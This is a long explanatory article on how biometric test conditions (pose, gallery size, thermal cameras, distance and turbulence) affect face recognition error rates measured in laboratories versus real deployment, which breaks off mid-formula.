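# From laboratory biometric datasets to real deployment: how pose, distance, lighting and temperature affect recognition

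## What a controlled biometric test measures

Biometric recognition is the automatic recognition of people from physical or behavioural traits such as face, fingerprints, palm veins or gait. People use it to unlock smartphones, and airports use it to board passengers. India's Aadhaar identity system has enrolled over 1.3 billion people, according to Jain, Deb and Engelsma (2021) in *Biometrics*.

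Researchers test most biometric systems on samples collected under controlled conditions, with even light, a clean sensor and a volunteer who stands where the operator points. In use, people turn their heads, walk past at a distance or arrive with cold hands. Head angle, distance, light, temperature and other measurable capture conditions, which statisticians call covariates, can change a system's error rate a great deal. A test result therefore describes a system under the conditions of the test, and using it to estimate the error rate at a station gate or a front door requires separate justification.

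### From capture to decision

A biometric system enrols people by recording a trait with a sensor and storing a reference sample for each person in a gallery. When someone presents the trait again, the sensor takes a new sample, called the probe. In verification, the person claims an identity, and the system compares the probe with the reference for that identity. In identification, the person makes no claim, and the system searches the whole gallery.

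After the sensor captures an image, software locates the trait in it, may sharpen or straighten it, and checks its quality. A feature extractor then reduces the sample to a compact description. If the extractor is a neural network, this description is a list of numbers called an embedding. Developers train the network to produce similar embeddings for two pictures of the same person and dissimilar ones for pictures of different people. The system computes a similarity score from two embeddings and declares a match if the score exceeds a threshold the operator has chosen. If the sensor or software detects a presentation but produces no usable sample, perhaps because the print is too faint, the outcome is a failure to acquire, and the system computes no score.

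A biometric test compares pairs of samples from the same person (genuine comparisons) and pairs from different people (impostor comparisons). Genuine comparisons generally score higher, but the two score distributions usually overlap, so no threshold separates them cleanly. The false accept rate (FAR) is the share of impostor comparisons that score above the threshold. The true accept rate (TAR) is the share of genuine comparisons that do, and one minus the TAR is the share of false rejects. In *On the Reliability of Biometric Datasets*, Fallahi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) define false accepts as the area of the impostor distribution above the threshold and false rejects as the area of the genuine distribution below it. Raising the threshold reduces false accepts but increases false rejects, so a TAR means little without the corresponding FAR.

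Many papers summarize this trade-off with the equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where false accepts and false rejects are equally frequent. A lower EER is better. The EER is useful for ranking algorithms, but few operators would choose that threshold. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), the international standard on biometric testing, deprecates the EER. It also reserves "false accept rate" (FAR) for whole transactions, which may allow several attempts, and uses "false match rate" for single comparisons. Research papers often use FAR for both.

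For identification, the usual measure is rank-1 accuracy, the share of probes whose highest-scoring gallery entry is the right person. It involves no threshold, and it tends to fall as the gallery grows. Ranking algorithms by rank-1 accuracy can also produce a different winner than ranking them by a measure that uses a threshold. In a contest that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran in 2017, algorithms searched for faces from surveillance video among up to 691,282 portraits. *The 2017 IARPA Face Recognition Prize Challenge (FRPC)* (Grother, Ngan and colleagues, 2017) reports that an algorithm from the company NTechLab most often ranked the right person first. Yitu, another company, won the prize because the rules also required the right person's score to clear a threshold, set so that only one in 1,000 searches for people outside the gallery returned anyone. At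 that threshold, Yitu's algorithm still missed about 20 per cent of the people it should have found.

### Stored data, staged trials and live operation

The cheapest kind of biometric test, known in the standard as a technology evaluation, uses stored data. Testers assemble a set of samples once and can then run any number of algorithms on the same files. Repeating the test gives the same numbers, which makes it the right test for comparing algorithms. However, the results apply only to those files. *Fundamental issues in biometric performance testing*, by Wayman, Possolo and Mansfield, discusses a NIST test of four fingerprint programs on four databases. At an FAR of 0.0001, one program's TAR ranged from 0.9845 to 0.9955 depending on the database, so its false reject rate varied more than threefold. Switching from one of these databases to another improved this program's result but worsened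 a competitor's.

A staged test, or scenario evaluation, has volunteers use complete systems, including sensors, in a setting that imitates the intended use. Its results therefore reflect sensor failures and the volunteers' behaviour. Wayman and colleagues describe tests of a hand-geometry reader, which recognises people by the shape of the hand, at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. In a 1991 trial it had an EER of 0.2 per cent. In 1993 a nearly identical device at the same threshold had an EER of 5 per cent. An internal enquiry found that one volunteer had been experimenting with ways of placing the hand, which had multiplied both error rates by 25, and Sandia withdrew the second report.

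A live test, or operational evaluation, observes an installed system with its real users. The conditions are therefore realistic, but the experimenter controls almost nothing and often cannot establish users' true identities. Genuine users who are rejected will probably complain, but impostors who are accepted will keep quiet, so the operator can estimate false rejects but has no comparable way of counting false accepts. A false reject also means something different in a live test, because organisers of a staged test can exclude attempts made in bad faith, whereas a live system records a rejection even if the user was confused, careless or had covered most of the face.

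Wayman and colleagues conclude that the three kinds of test measure quantities that cannot be directly compared, so widely varying results for the same technology should not be surprising. An organisation with enough money can run the tests in sequence. The National Academies' *Biometric Recognition* (2010) describes how Walt Disney World, which had used biometrics at its turnstiles since 1996, took candidate devices from the laboratory through stored-data and staged tests to live evaluation. But the large majority of tests use stored data or staged trials, according to ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2007), the part of the standard that covers those two methods.

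### Weighting errors by condition

The relation between a test and the error rate in use has a simple arithmetical form. Divide the circumstances of capture into conditions that do not overlap and that together cover every case. Let q(c) be the share of presentations in use that fall under condition c, and let e(c) be the system's error rate under that condition. Then

expected error in use = Σ q(c) × e(c),

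where the sum runs over all conditions. The formula holds for any measure that is a plain share of comparisons at a fixed threshold, so it works equally well with the TAR in place of the error. It fails for EERs, because the EER of each condition sits at a threshold of its own.

Take a camera at a building entrance, with numbers invented for the purpose:

| Condition | Share of probes, q(c) | TAR under the condition | Contribution |
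|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal and near | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| Head turned | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Far away | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| All probes | 1.00 | | 0.81 |

A laboratory that photographs volunteers from the front at close range would correctly measure a TAR of 0.95 for this system, but the TAR at the entrance would still be 0.81. If a better dataset included turned heads, in the right proportion to frontal ones, but no distant faces, its overall TAR would be 0.78 divided by 0.90, or about 0.87, which is still too high. That dataset supports only a range for the TAR in use, from 0.57 + 0.21 = 0.78 if the system fails on every distant probe to 0.88 if it succeeds on every one. The data provide no evidence for favouring either end of that range.

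Even this range assumes that somebody has counted how often people at the entrance turn their heads or stand far away, and that count has to come from the site. A difference between the mix of samples in a test and the mix in use is called a distribution shift. If only the mix differs, reweighting corrects for it. ISO/IEC permits such weighting when the volunteers do not represent the target population, provided that the report gives the method and the separate error rates for each class of volunteer. Reweighting cannot account for a condition that the test left out, because there is no e(c) to weight.

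The error rates under each condition also apply poorly to other software and images. *Lessons from Collecting a Million Biometric Samples*, by Flynn, Bowyer and Phillips, reviews a decade of data collection at the University of Notre Dame and the analyses of capture conditions that used the data. Simple measures could characterise how an algorithm performed on one data set, but those characterisations did not generalise to new algorithms and data sets. A measured effect of head angle is thus specific to the software and images tested. It often also includes the effects of other conditions, because conditions tend to change together, such as distance, weather and image blur outdoors.

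### A threshold carried from the laboratory

Every e(c) in the formula must refer to the threshold in use. Operators commonly choose that threshold from test data, for example at the point where the FAR is 0.001, and then keep it fixed. The FAR is the share of impostor scores above the threshold, so it changes when those scores change, even if the threshold stays the same.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that impostor scores in the laboratory follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 3.09 gives an FAR of 0.001. If the cameras at the site produce less clear images in which strangers look more alike, impostor scores might rise by half a standard deviation. The same threshold would then give an FAR of 0.0048, letting through nearly five times as many impostors. An equal shift downwards would cut the FAR to about 0.0002, making the threshold stricter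 than the operator intended.

Grother and colleagues measured this effect for head angle. For each algorithm, they set the threshold that gave an FAR of 0.001 on pairs of near-frontal photographs (heads turned no more than about 15 degrees), then applied it to pairs at other angles. Many of the more accurate algorithms kept a nearly constant FAR. Some had fewer false accepts when the two angles differed, which is consistent with being unable to match such pairs at all. Others had more, which Grother and colleagues describe as a security vulnerability in applications such as phone unlocking.

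The finding affects how to read a table that gives the TAR "at FAR 0.001" separately for each condition. If the researchers reset the threshold for every row, the table describes a system that measures the condition and then picks a suitable threshold. A lock with one fixed threshold will have a different FAR in each condition, and its TAR will differ from the published figure. For systems that use the same threshold for all conditions, ISO/IEC suggests joining the points of equal threshold on the conditions' error curves to show the shift.

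Test results also depend on the choice of impostors. NIST compared faces without matching them for sex, age or race, and Grother and colleagues acknowledge that such impostors are easier to reject. A person who borrows a relative's pass is harder to reject, even without a disguise.

### Discarded samples and failed captures

A dataset can also lose difficult samples after collection. According to Wayman and colleagues, people who select a test set from a larger database systematically remove problems such as blank or poor-quality images. In the formula, this lowers both the weight of the hard conditions and the measured error within each condition, since the worst examples are gone.

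Failures to acquire are easier to overlook. In another invented example, genuine users make 1,000 attempts, of which 80 yield no usable sample. The system compares the remaining 920 and wrongly rejects 46. The TAR is 874 out of 920, or 0.95, over completed comparisons, but 874 out of 1,000, or 0.87, over all attempts. Both figures are legitimate under ISO/IEC, which excludes failures to acquire from error rates for single comparisons and includes them in those for whole transactions. A paper can mislead, however, if it reports the higher figure without the number of failures. A stored dataset makes that omission easy because it may have no record of attempts in which the sensor captured nothing. A stricter quality check can also raise the TAR over completed comparisons, since it reduces errors among the samples that pass while increasing the number that fail.

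Grother and colleagues closed this loophole in their contest by giving every comparison with a failed sample the lowest possible score. A failure on a genuine user's photograph therefore counted as a false reject. The rule also slightly lowered the measured FAR, because a failed sample could not match the wrong person.

Testers need to discard some samples because databases contain wrong labels. NIST has estimated the rate at about one in 1,000 for government collections. A picture filed under the wrong name makes a correct rejection look like an error. Using low scores to decide what to remove is risky, however. The ISO/IEC standard requires testers to set their exclusion criteria in advance, apply them independently of the comparison scores and report how many samples they excluded. It also warns about software that saves a sample only when it matches an enrolled reference. A test using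 only those saved samples would severely underestimate false rejects.

### Why more subjects do not supply a missing condition

Testing more samples reduces sampling error, which is one kind of uncertainty in a measured error rate. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5 per cent when p is approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A test with no errors in 300 independent trials therefore supports the claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the error rate is 1 per cent or less. With no errors in 30,000 trials, the bound drops to 0.01 per cent.

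The bound applies only to the conditions that the trials sampled. If the laboratory from the earlier example runs 30,000 independent genuine comparisons on frontal, near faces without a false reject, it has shown that false rejects are very rare under that condition. But turned heads and distant faces make up the other 40 per cent of probes at the entrance, so the overall false reject rate there could still be anywhere from zero to 40 per cent. Testing another million frontal faces would not lower that upper limit. ISO/IEC states more generally that, beyond a certain test size, errors due to bias in the test environment or in the choice of subjects exceed those due to the size of the test.

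Even within one condition, the number of samples can be misleading, because trials that share a person are not independent. Ten comparisons from each of 100 people carry less information than one from each of 1,000. The Notre Dame collection that Flynn and colleagues describe holds about a million samples from only 3,145 people, most of them undergraduates.

Measuring a very low error rate takes a great many comparisons. Fallahi and colleagues give a rule of thumb by which measuring an FAR of 0.001 to within about 6 per cent of its value takes a million impostor comparisons. They regard their estimate of the uncertainty as a lower bound and note that biometric studies rarely report any uncertainty.

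### Photographs from the web

Because laboratory data is artificial, some researchers collected pictures "in the wild", meaning pictures that nobody had staged for research. Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a set of photographs of 5,749 people downloaded from the web, became the best-known test of this kind for faces. Such photographs are still not a random sample, because a photographer chose the moment and somebody then thought the result worth publishing.

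The same selection affects a later and larger set of press pictures, 141,331 images of 3,548 adults, on which Grother and colleagues tested algorithms. Professionals took most of the pictures, and they avoid poor focus and exposure and do not select pictures that have them. The images were still difficult, with heads turned as far as full profile and hands and hair covering parts of faces. The best algorithm reached a TAR of only 0.78 at an FAR of 0.001. Such a collection gives a lot of weight to pose and hardly any to blur or bad exposure, while a test for a car-park camera at dusk may need nearly the reverse.

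LFW has also become too small and too easy for its old role. *What is a Goldilocks Face Verification Test Set?* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2024) reports that recent systems exceed 99.8 per cent accuracy on it, or about a dozen errors in 6,000 pairs. Only 3,000 of the pairs are impostors, so by the 3/n rule, a system that falsely accepts none of them can only be shown to have an FAR of 0.001 or less. Many government searches need far lower rates.

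Wu and colleagues also checked whether the test subjects appeared in training data. About 47 per cent of the people in LFW were also in MS1MV2, a popular training set gathered from the web. Training with those people removed lowered accuracy on LFW only slightly, by an average of 0.03 percentage points compared with a cleaned training set that kept them. On CFP-FP, a harder test with profile views, the same procedure lowered accuracy by 0.12 points.

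The capture conditions made a larger difference. In *QUIS-CAMPI*, Neves, Moreno and Proença argue that LFW and similar sets are still partly constrained, and they built an alternative using an automatic camera that zoomed in on people crossing a car park up to 50 metres away. They ran six face recognition methods on both sets under the same protocol. The best method's accuracy in deciding whether two pictures showed the same person fell from 90.2 per cent on LFW to 81.7 per cent on the outdoor images. The six methods lost between 1.7 and 10.6 percentage points, and the smallest loss was well within the variation between test rounds. Low resolution is unlikely to explain the drop, because about 99 per cent of the outdoor faces had more than 60 pixels between the eyes, the minimum that Neves and colleagues give for commercial software. All six methods are old and rely on hand-designed image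 features, so the size of the loss is a poor guide to how current networks would perform.

The car-park camera sometimes followed the wrong object or missed the face, and the researchers screened the images by hand before adding them to the set. The 81.7 per cent figure therefore excludes these failures, which an installed system would have to handle.

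## Head pose in matching thermal to ordinary face images

A head can rotate about three axes. Yaw is rotation about the vertical axis, as in shaking the head. Pitch is the up-and-down rotation of a nod, and roll is a tilt towards one shoulder. Roll harms matching the least, because software can rotate the picture until the eyes are level. Yaw and pitch are harder to correct because they change which parts of the face the camera can record. When a head is turned far to one side, much of the cheek farther from the camera is hidden, and the features still in view appear closer together than in a frontal picture.

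Many systems compare two embeddings by their cosine similarity, which treats each list of numbers as an arrow and measures the cosine of the angle between them. The score is 1 if the arrows point the same way. A network trained mostly on frontal faces tends to give a turned face an embedding that points in a different direction from the same person's frontal one, so the genuine score drops towards the range of impostor scores. Errors can also begin earlier, when software locates the eyes, nose and mouth to align the picture. If it misplaces them, the network receives a distorted face.

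Recent networks can recognise faces in ordinary photographs even at fairly large yaw angles. In *Towards Large-Scale Pose-Invariant Face Recognition Using Face Defrontalization*, Mesec and Jović (2025) tested a ResNet-50, a widely used type of network, on 137 people from the laboratory collection Multi-PIE. Its rank-1 accuracy was 100 per cent up to a yaw of 45 degrees, 99.5 per cent at 60 degrees and 95.6 per cent at 75 degrees, but only 70.0 per cent in full profile. Results are far worse when the probe image comes from a thermal camera.

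### A thermal test with 900 people

A thermal camera records the heat that skin gives off, so it works in the dark. But galleries usually hold ordinary photographs, and thermal images lack the fine texture that networks trained on photographs rely on. In *VTF900*, Abaare, Ianetta and colleagues (2026) present the largest collection so far, by number of people, for matching the two kinds of image. They seated 900 volunteers about 2.1 metres from an ordinary and a thermal camera, in an evenly lit room at constant temperature. The volunteers faced the cameras, then turned their heads towards marked points up to about 60 degrees to either side.

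The main test uses the 888 people with enough pictures. Each has ten frontal photographs in the gallery and 20 thermal probes, ten frontal and ten with some yaw. A probe's score against a person is its highest cosine similarity with any of that person's ten photographs.

No recognition network in the test had trained on VTF900. Six of the seven had trained on ARL-VTF, the collection that Poster, Thielke and colleagues (2021) present in *A Large-Scale, Time-Synchronized Visible and Thermal Face Dataset*. ViT-B, DINOv2 and Swin-S are transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and weigh the relations between them. DPIT and its predecessor RST are convolutional networks, which build up features from neighbouring pixels. All the TARs below are at an FAR of 1 per cent:

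| System | TAR, frontal probes (%) | TAR, turned probes (%) | Share of frontal TAR kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 49.8 | 25.4 | 0.51 |
| DINOv2 | 49.0 | 27.3 | 0.56 |
| DPIT-ResNet50 | 47.0 | 31.9 | 0.68 |
| Swin-S | 37.4 | 26.6 | 0.71 |
| DPIT-VGG16 | 26.4 | 18.9 | 0.72 |
| RST | 26.4 | 10.5 | 0.40 |

The seventh system, a VGG16 network not adapted to thermal images, reached 1.8 per cent on frontal probes, barely above the 1 per cent that random scores would give.

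Turning the head roughly halved the TAR of the two systems that did best on frontal probes. The TAR of DPIT-ResNet50 fell less, by 15 percentage points, so that system moved from third place to first. If all ten probes of a person succeeded or failed together, the standard error of a TAR near 50 per cent would be √(0.5 × 0.5 / 888), or about 1.7 points. On this cautious assumption, chance could explain ViT-B's lead of 2.8 points over DPIT-ResNet50 on frontal probes, but is unlikely to explain DPIT-ResNet50's lead of 6.5 points over ViT-B on turned probes.

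None of these systems is close to usable. Even at an FAR of 1 per cent, ten times the rate NIST used to compare algorithms on press photographs, the best system rejected half of the genuine frontal probes. The two TAR columns may also use different thresholds. "Turned" covers every yaw above zero up to 60 degrees, so it mixes slight turns with near-profiles, and the results don't show the angle at which the systems begin to fail.

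Two features of the test probably make its results better than an installation would achieve. The first is how the faces were aligned. Poster and colleagues trained a landmark detector on thermal faces from ARL-VTF, and it badly misplaced the landmarks in 0.8 per cent of frontal images but in 58.7 per cent of images from the head-turning sequence. Its errors grew sharply beyond 20 degrees of yaw. Abaare and colleagues avoided some of this trouble by fine-tuning a detector on VTF900's own thermal images, although the recognition networks were new to the collection.

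The other is timing, because 715 of the 900 people came only once, so their gallery photographs and probes date from the same visit. Schulz, Funk and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Study of Facial Biometrics at the BEZ*, followed more than 400 people at a German test centre for over two and a half years, using ordinary cameras. They found that comparison scores fluctuated more between individual days than over the whole period, and a test within a single visit does not capture this day-to-day variation.

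Turning the head also reduces accuracy when both images are ordinary photographs, so thermal imaging does not account for all of the loss. Poster and colleagues tested this with the older network VGG-Face. At an FAR of 1 per cent, its TAR fell from 99.8 per cent on frontal probes to 28.5 per cent on the head-turning sequence. Mesec and Jović's results suggest that a newer network would lose much less, although they used a different measure and collection.

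### Why the ranking reversed

Abaare and colleagues attribute the reversal to the features each network uses. They think transformers rely more on the overall structure of the face, which turning the head disturbs, so the embeddings move closer to those of other people. They think DPIT-ResNet50 relies on more local features, which change less. They did not test this explanation, because no experiment in the paper measures which features a network uses. The results in the table only partly fit the explanation. RST is convolutional, like DPIT, but lost the largest share of its TAR. Swin-S is a transformer but kept slightly more of its TAR than DPIT-ResNet50 did, though it might count as a local method because it relates patches within small windows.

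DPIT also differs from the transformers in its training. Nimpa Fondje, Hu and Riggan (2022), in *Learning Domain and Pose Invariance for Thermal-to-Visible Face Recognition*, designed it specifically for turned thermal faces. DPIT passes both pictures through a network already trained on ordinary images, but stops before the last layers, which respond most to fine texture. A small additional network then converts the thermal features into ones that resemble those of a frontal photograph. Training minimises

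L = L_C + λ L_P, with L_P = Σ ‖ψ(frontal photograph) − ψ(turned thermal image)‖²,

where ψ is the embedding and the sum runs over pairs of pictures of the same person. The term L_C penalises wrong identifications, and L_P penalises any distance between the turned thermal embedding and the frontal one. The weight λ is only 0.00001.

Nimpa Fondje and colleagues tested the same architecture with and without the pose term. On turned faces from ARL-VTF, the TAR at an FAR of 1 per cent was 66.1 per cent with the term and 34.2 per cent without it. Because the architecture was the same, local features cannot explain the difference. The transformers in VTF900 were trained without any such term, so training is at least as plausible a cause of the reversal as architecture. Abaare and colleagues did not train ViT-B with the pose term, which would help to separate the two explanations.

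### One network in two laboratories

DPIT-ResNet50 performed much worse on VTF900 than on ARL-VTF. In the published results on ARL-VTF, it reached a TAR of 100 per cent on frontal probes and 66.1 per cent on turned ones, at an FAR of 1 per cent. These figures are for test subjects who do not wear glasses, and results for the others were similar when they took their glasses off. On VTF900, using weights that Nimpa Fondje and colleagues had released, it reached 47.0 and 31.9 per cent. The change of collection lowered TAR by 53 points on frontal faces, more than three times as much as turning the head did within VTF900. It lowered TAR by 34 points on turned faces, even though the turns in ARL-VTF went as far as 90 degrees.

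In both collections, volunteers sat indoors, 2.1 metres from the cameras, and the people used for testing were not in the training data. But ARL-VTF used a long-wavelength thermal camera, covering 7.5 to 13.5 micrometres, while the VTF900 thermal camera covers 0.7 to 5 micrometres. The ordinary cameras, alignment software and volunteers also differed. The comparison cannot show how much each difference contributed to the loss, but the thermal camera seems the most likely main cause.

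Gallery size matters a great deal for identification, but it does not explain a fall from 100 to 47 per cent in verification. Abaare and colleagues attribute some of the difficulty to gallery size, arguing that a larger gallery brings more impostors close to the threshold. The number of such impostors does rise, but the FAR is the proportion of impostor comparisons that are accepted. Adding more people of the same kind also adds easy impostors in proportion, so the expected TAR at a given FAR stays the same.

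The ARL-VTF result may somewhat overstate DPIT's accuracy. Nimpa Fondje and colleagues compared several embedding sizes and activation functions, and they seem to have chosen among them using the test images, because the figures for the chosen settings match the main test result to the last digit. DPIT also did much worse on other collections. After fine-tuning on two small collections, ARL-MMF and Tufts, it reached TARs of 33.8 and 31.6 per cent on turned faces, close to its result on VTF900 without fine-tuning. The researchers attribute the drop to the small amount of training data and, for Tufts, to older cameras.

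RST's frontal TAR fell even more, from 96.8 per cent on ARL-VTF to 26.4 per cent on VTF900. A buyer who had read only the ARL-VTF results would have expected either method to work almost perfectly on people who sit still and face the camera.

### Gallery size

In identification, the number of people in the gallery has a large effect on accuracy, even when the picture and the network stay the same. If a probe's true match outscores 99.9 per cent of strangers, and the strangers' scores are independent, the true match ranks first among 100 people with a probability of 0.999⁹⁹, or 0.91. Among 888 people, the probability falls to 0.999⁸⁸⁷, or 0.41.

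Abaare and colleagues ran the same systems with galleries of different sizes and found this rank-1 accuracy, in per cent:

| People in gallery | DINOv2, frontal | DINOv2, turned | DPIT-ResNet50, frontal | DPIT-ResNet50, turned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 58.2 | 27.4 | 55.9 | 38.1 |
| 200 | 49.5 | 21.1 | 46.1 | 30.7 |
| 400 | 36.8 | 14.2 | 37.1 | 23.2 |
| 888 | 23.9 | 8.6 | 27.4 | 15.8 |

DINOv2's accuracy on frontal probes fell 34 points when the gallery grew from 100 to 888 people. With the gallery fixed at 100, turning the head lowered accuracy by 31 points. If frontal results from a small gallery were compared with turned-head results from a large one, both losses would appear to come from pose. Earlier collections for this task had galleries of about 100 people at most, so their rank-1 figures are a poor guide to accuracy in a search among thousands.

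Whether pose matters more in a larger gallery depends on how the loss is measured. As the gallery grows, the drop in DINOv2's accuracy from turning the head shrinks from 31 to 15 percentage points, because its accuracy is already lower. The relative drop grows from 53 to 64 per cent.

The choice of system also depends on how an operator uses the results. With 888 people and frontal probes, DPIT-ResNet50 ranks the right person first more often than DINOv2. But if an officer reviews the ten best candidates, DINOv2 includes the right person for 72.7 per cent of frontal probes, against 64.2 per cent for DPIT-ResNet50. For turned probes, DPIT-ResNet50 leads on this measure too, with 45.8 per cent against 34.9 per cent.

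### Enrolling several poses

An operator cannot make passers-by face the camera but can often photograph people from several sides at enrolment. Abaare and colleagues tried this in a second protocol. It enrols all of each person's ordinary photographs (115 on average), including those with the head turned, and averages their embeddings into a single template.

At an FAR of 1 per cent, TAR on turned probes rose from 31.9 to 36.1 per cent for DPIT-ResNet50, from 25.4 to 29.0 per cent for ViT-B and from 27.3 to 30.1 per cent for DINOv2. It fell by 0.3 points for the weaker DPIT-VGG16. With 100 people in the gallery, rank-1 accuracy on turned probes rose by about four points for each of the three stronger systems and fell slightly for Swin-S.

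These gains are modest, and their cause is uncertain. The second protocol covers all 900 people instead of 888, and Abaare and colleagues warn that the absolute figures are not directly comparable. The protocol also changes the probes, the number of enrolled pictures and the scoring method. DPIT-ResNet50 improved by 3.4 points on frontal probes too, which suggests that some of the benefit comes from having more pictures rather than more poses. Its gap between frontal and turned probes narrowed by less than one point.

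Averaging embeddings may lose some of the information in the extra poses, since the mean of a frontal and a profile embedding may represent neither well. Keeping four templates per person instead of averaging them raised DINOv2's rank-1 accuracy on turned probes from 10.4 to 13.0 per cent among 900 people, but it lowered DPIT-ResNet50's accuracy and did not consistently help the other systems.

### Straightening the face by software

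Another remedy, called frontalisation, is to generate a frontal picture from the turned one before comparing. The evidence for it comes from ordinary photographs. Mesec and Jović report that one such method, FFWM, reached a rank-1 accuracy of 93.2 per cent on full profiles in Multi-PIE, against 70.0 per cent for their plain ResNet-50. On CFP-FP, whose profile photographs come from outside the laboratory, their ResNet-50 verified 97.9 per cent of pairs correctly from the original pictures, but only 85.2 per cent after FFWM had frontalised them. FFWM was trained on images of other people in Multi-PIE, and Mesec and Jović suspect that it fits that dataset too closely.

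Norman and Farid (2025), in *Does Head Pose Correction Improve Biometric Facial Recognition?*, found similar harm with other software. They built line-ups from web photographs, each with one picture of the right person and five similar-looking alternatives. The recognition network ArcFace chose correctly in 89.5 per cent of line-ups. Its accuracy fell to 80.4 per cent after one frontalisation method had processed every picture, and to 43.4 per cent after another. The processed faces looked better but had lost details that distinguish people.

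Frontalisation worked better when used selectively. Norman and Farid trained a classifier to predict which line-ups ArcFace would get wrong, and applied frontalisation and sharpening only to those, which raised accuracy to 92.8 per cent. The classifier learned from the same collection of photographs, so its performance on images from another source is unknown. Mistakes by the classifier would be harmful, because the treatment made ArcFace fail on 60 per cent of the line-ups that it had previously solved.

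### Pitch

VTF900 provides almost no evidence on how pitch affects matching. Only 188 people have pictures in both spectra with the head tipped up or down, and the turned probes in the main test vary in yaw alone. This is a serious gap for surveillance, since a camera near the ceiling records most faces from above.

Grimmer, Rathgeb and Busch (2023), in *Pose Impact Estimation on Face Recognition using 3D-Aware Synthetic Data*, studied yaw and pitch using generated faces. Their dataset, Syn-YawPitch, has 144 pictures of each of 1,000 artificial people, with different combinations of yaw and pitch and the rest of the face kept as constant as the generator allows. They compared every picture with a frontal one of the same person, using five recognition systems for ordinary photographs. Performance was stable while both angles stayed within 20 degrees. Beyond 30 degrees of positive pitch, errors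 rose steeply, with false reject rates above 80 per cent at a false accept rate of 1 per cent. All five systems handled yaw better than pitch.

This result covers a narrow range of angles. The generator could not produce the angles that Grimmer and colleagues requested, so they measured the actual angles with a pose estimator. A request for 90 degrees of yaw produced 45 degrees on one side and 34 on the other, and pitch ranged only from −21 to 34 degrees. "Beyond 30 degrees" therefore means angles close to the generator's limit, where it had few training images and the faces may be less faithful.

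A test on real faces gives only indirect support to the finding that pitch does more harm than yaw. Grimmer and colleagues used the synthetic scores to build a formula that predicts a picture's usefulness from yaw and pitch, then applied it to about 15,000 real pictures of some 20 people. For all five systems, discarding the pictures it rated lowest reduced false rejects more than discarding those rated lowest by a draft ISO/IEC formula. The draft formula, 100 cos² of the angle, treats yaw and pitch alike. The new one penalises pitch more heavily, but it also differs in other ways that may have contributed to the improvement.

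### Poses and lights missing from training

A system may fail on turned heads because they show too little of the face or because its training data contained too few of them. Kortylewski, Egger and colleagues (2017) used computer-generated faces to separate these causes in *Empirically Analyzing the Effect of Dataset Biases on Deep Face Recognition Systems*. They trained AlexNet and VGG-16 to recognise 30 artificial people from pictures that omitted chosen poses or lighting conditions, then tested both networks on the full range.

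When the training pictures covered every yaw angle evenly, AlexNet recognised 99.98 per cent of the test pictures, including profiles, so the profiles held enough information to tell 30 people apart. When training stopped at 45 degrees on either side, recognition dropped steeply beyond that angle, and the overall rate was 77.6 per cent for AlexNet and 85.9 per cent for VGG-16. The gaps between training poses mattered less. Trained on only three views, at −45, 0 and 45 degrees, VGG-16 recognised every face in between.

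Missing light directions reduced accuracy much less. After training only on frontal faces lit from one side, AlexNet still recognised 95.6 per cent of pictures across the full range of light directions, and VGG-16 recognised 93.7 per cent. Kortylewski and colleagues suggest that the networks rely on local changes in brightness, which the direction of light affects less than a turn of the head does. However, their simulated light cast no hard shadows, which probably made the task easier. A small check with photographs of 30 people from Multi-PIE produced similar patterns for pose and light.

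In another experiment, half of the artificial people appeared in training turned only to the left and the other half turned only to the right. The networks barely improved at recognising a person from the side missing from that person's training images, even though the training set as a whole covered both sides. This result does not hold for current systems. Mesec and Jović's ResNet-50 was trained on 5.8 million pictures of about 85,000 people, and it recognised people outside that set at a yaw of 60 degrees almost without error. With that much data, what a network learns about pose from some people evidently helps it to recognise others.

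Adding the missing poses to the training data still helped with extreme poses. Mesec and Jović turned about a fifth of their training pictures into artificial profiles, which raised rank-1 accuracy on full profiles in Multi-PIE from 70.0 to 78.6 per cent. On CFP-FP, accuracy rose only from 97.9 to 98.1 per cent.

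## Distance outdoors, up to one kilometre

In VTF900, volunteers sat about 2.1 metres from the cameras. Outdoors the distance may be hundreds of metres, and the image of the head shrinks in proportion:

pixels on the head = (focal length × head height) ÷ (distance × pixel size).

Distance alone is a poor guide to the detail in a picture, because a longer focal length gives stronger magnification. With a 1,000 mm lens and pixels 5 micrometres wide, a head 0.24 metres high is 96 pixels tall at 500 metres and 48 at 1,000 metres. With a 50 mm lens, common in everyday photography, and the same pixel size, it is only 24 pixels tall at 100 metres.

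Magnification narrows the view. If a picture 2,000 pixels wide covers 10 metres of ground, each pixel covers 5 millimetres and a head spans 48 pixels at any distance. Doubling that to 96 pixels halves the view to 5 metres, so a walking person leaves it sooner.

### Blur, compression and turbulent air

A head that is 96 pixels tall can still lack detail. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) lists range, compression and motion blur as separate causes of poor resolution in video. Someone walking across the view at 1.4 metres per second moves 14 millimetres during a 1/100-second exposure. With the 1,000 mm lens, each pixel covers 2.5 millimetres at 500 metres, so this movement blurs every detail across more than five pixels. A shorter exposure reduces the blur but also lets in less light. Poor focus and a shaking mount also blur the picture.

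After the sensor captures an image, the recorder compresses it to save storage or bandwidth. Compression discards fine detail, which makes neighbouring pixels more alike but leaves the number of pixels unchanged.

Turbulence distorts the light before it reaches the lens. Warm and cool air bend light by slightly different amounts, and moving pockets of air shift and blur parts of the picture from moment to moment. Physicists express the strength of turbulence as Cₙ², the refractive index structure constant, which an instrument called a scintillometer measures along a path through the air. A standard approximation gives the resulting blur, averaged over time and measured at the person's face:

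blur ≈ λL ÷ r₀, with r₀ = (0.16 k² Cₙ² L)^(−3/5),

where λ is the wavelength of the light, k is 2π/λ and L is the distance. The length r₀ is roughly the lens diameter beyond which a wider lens no longer gives a sharper picture.

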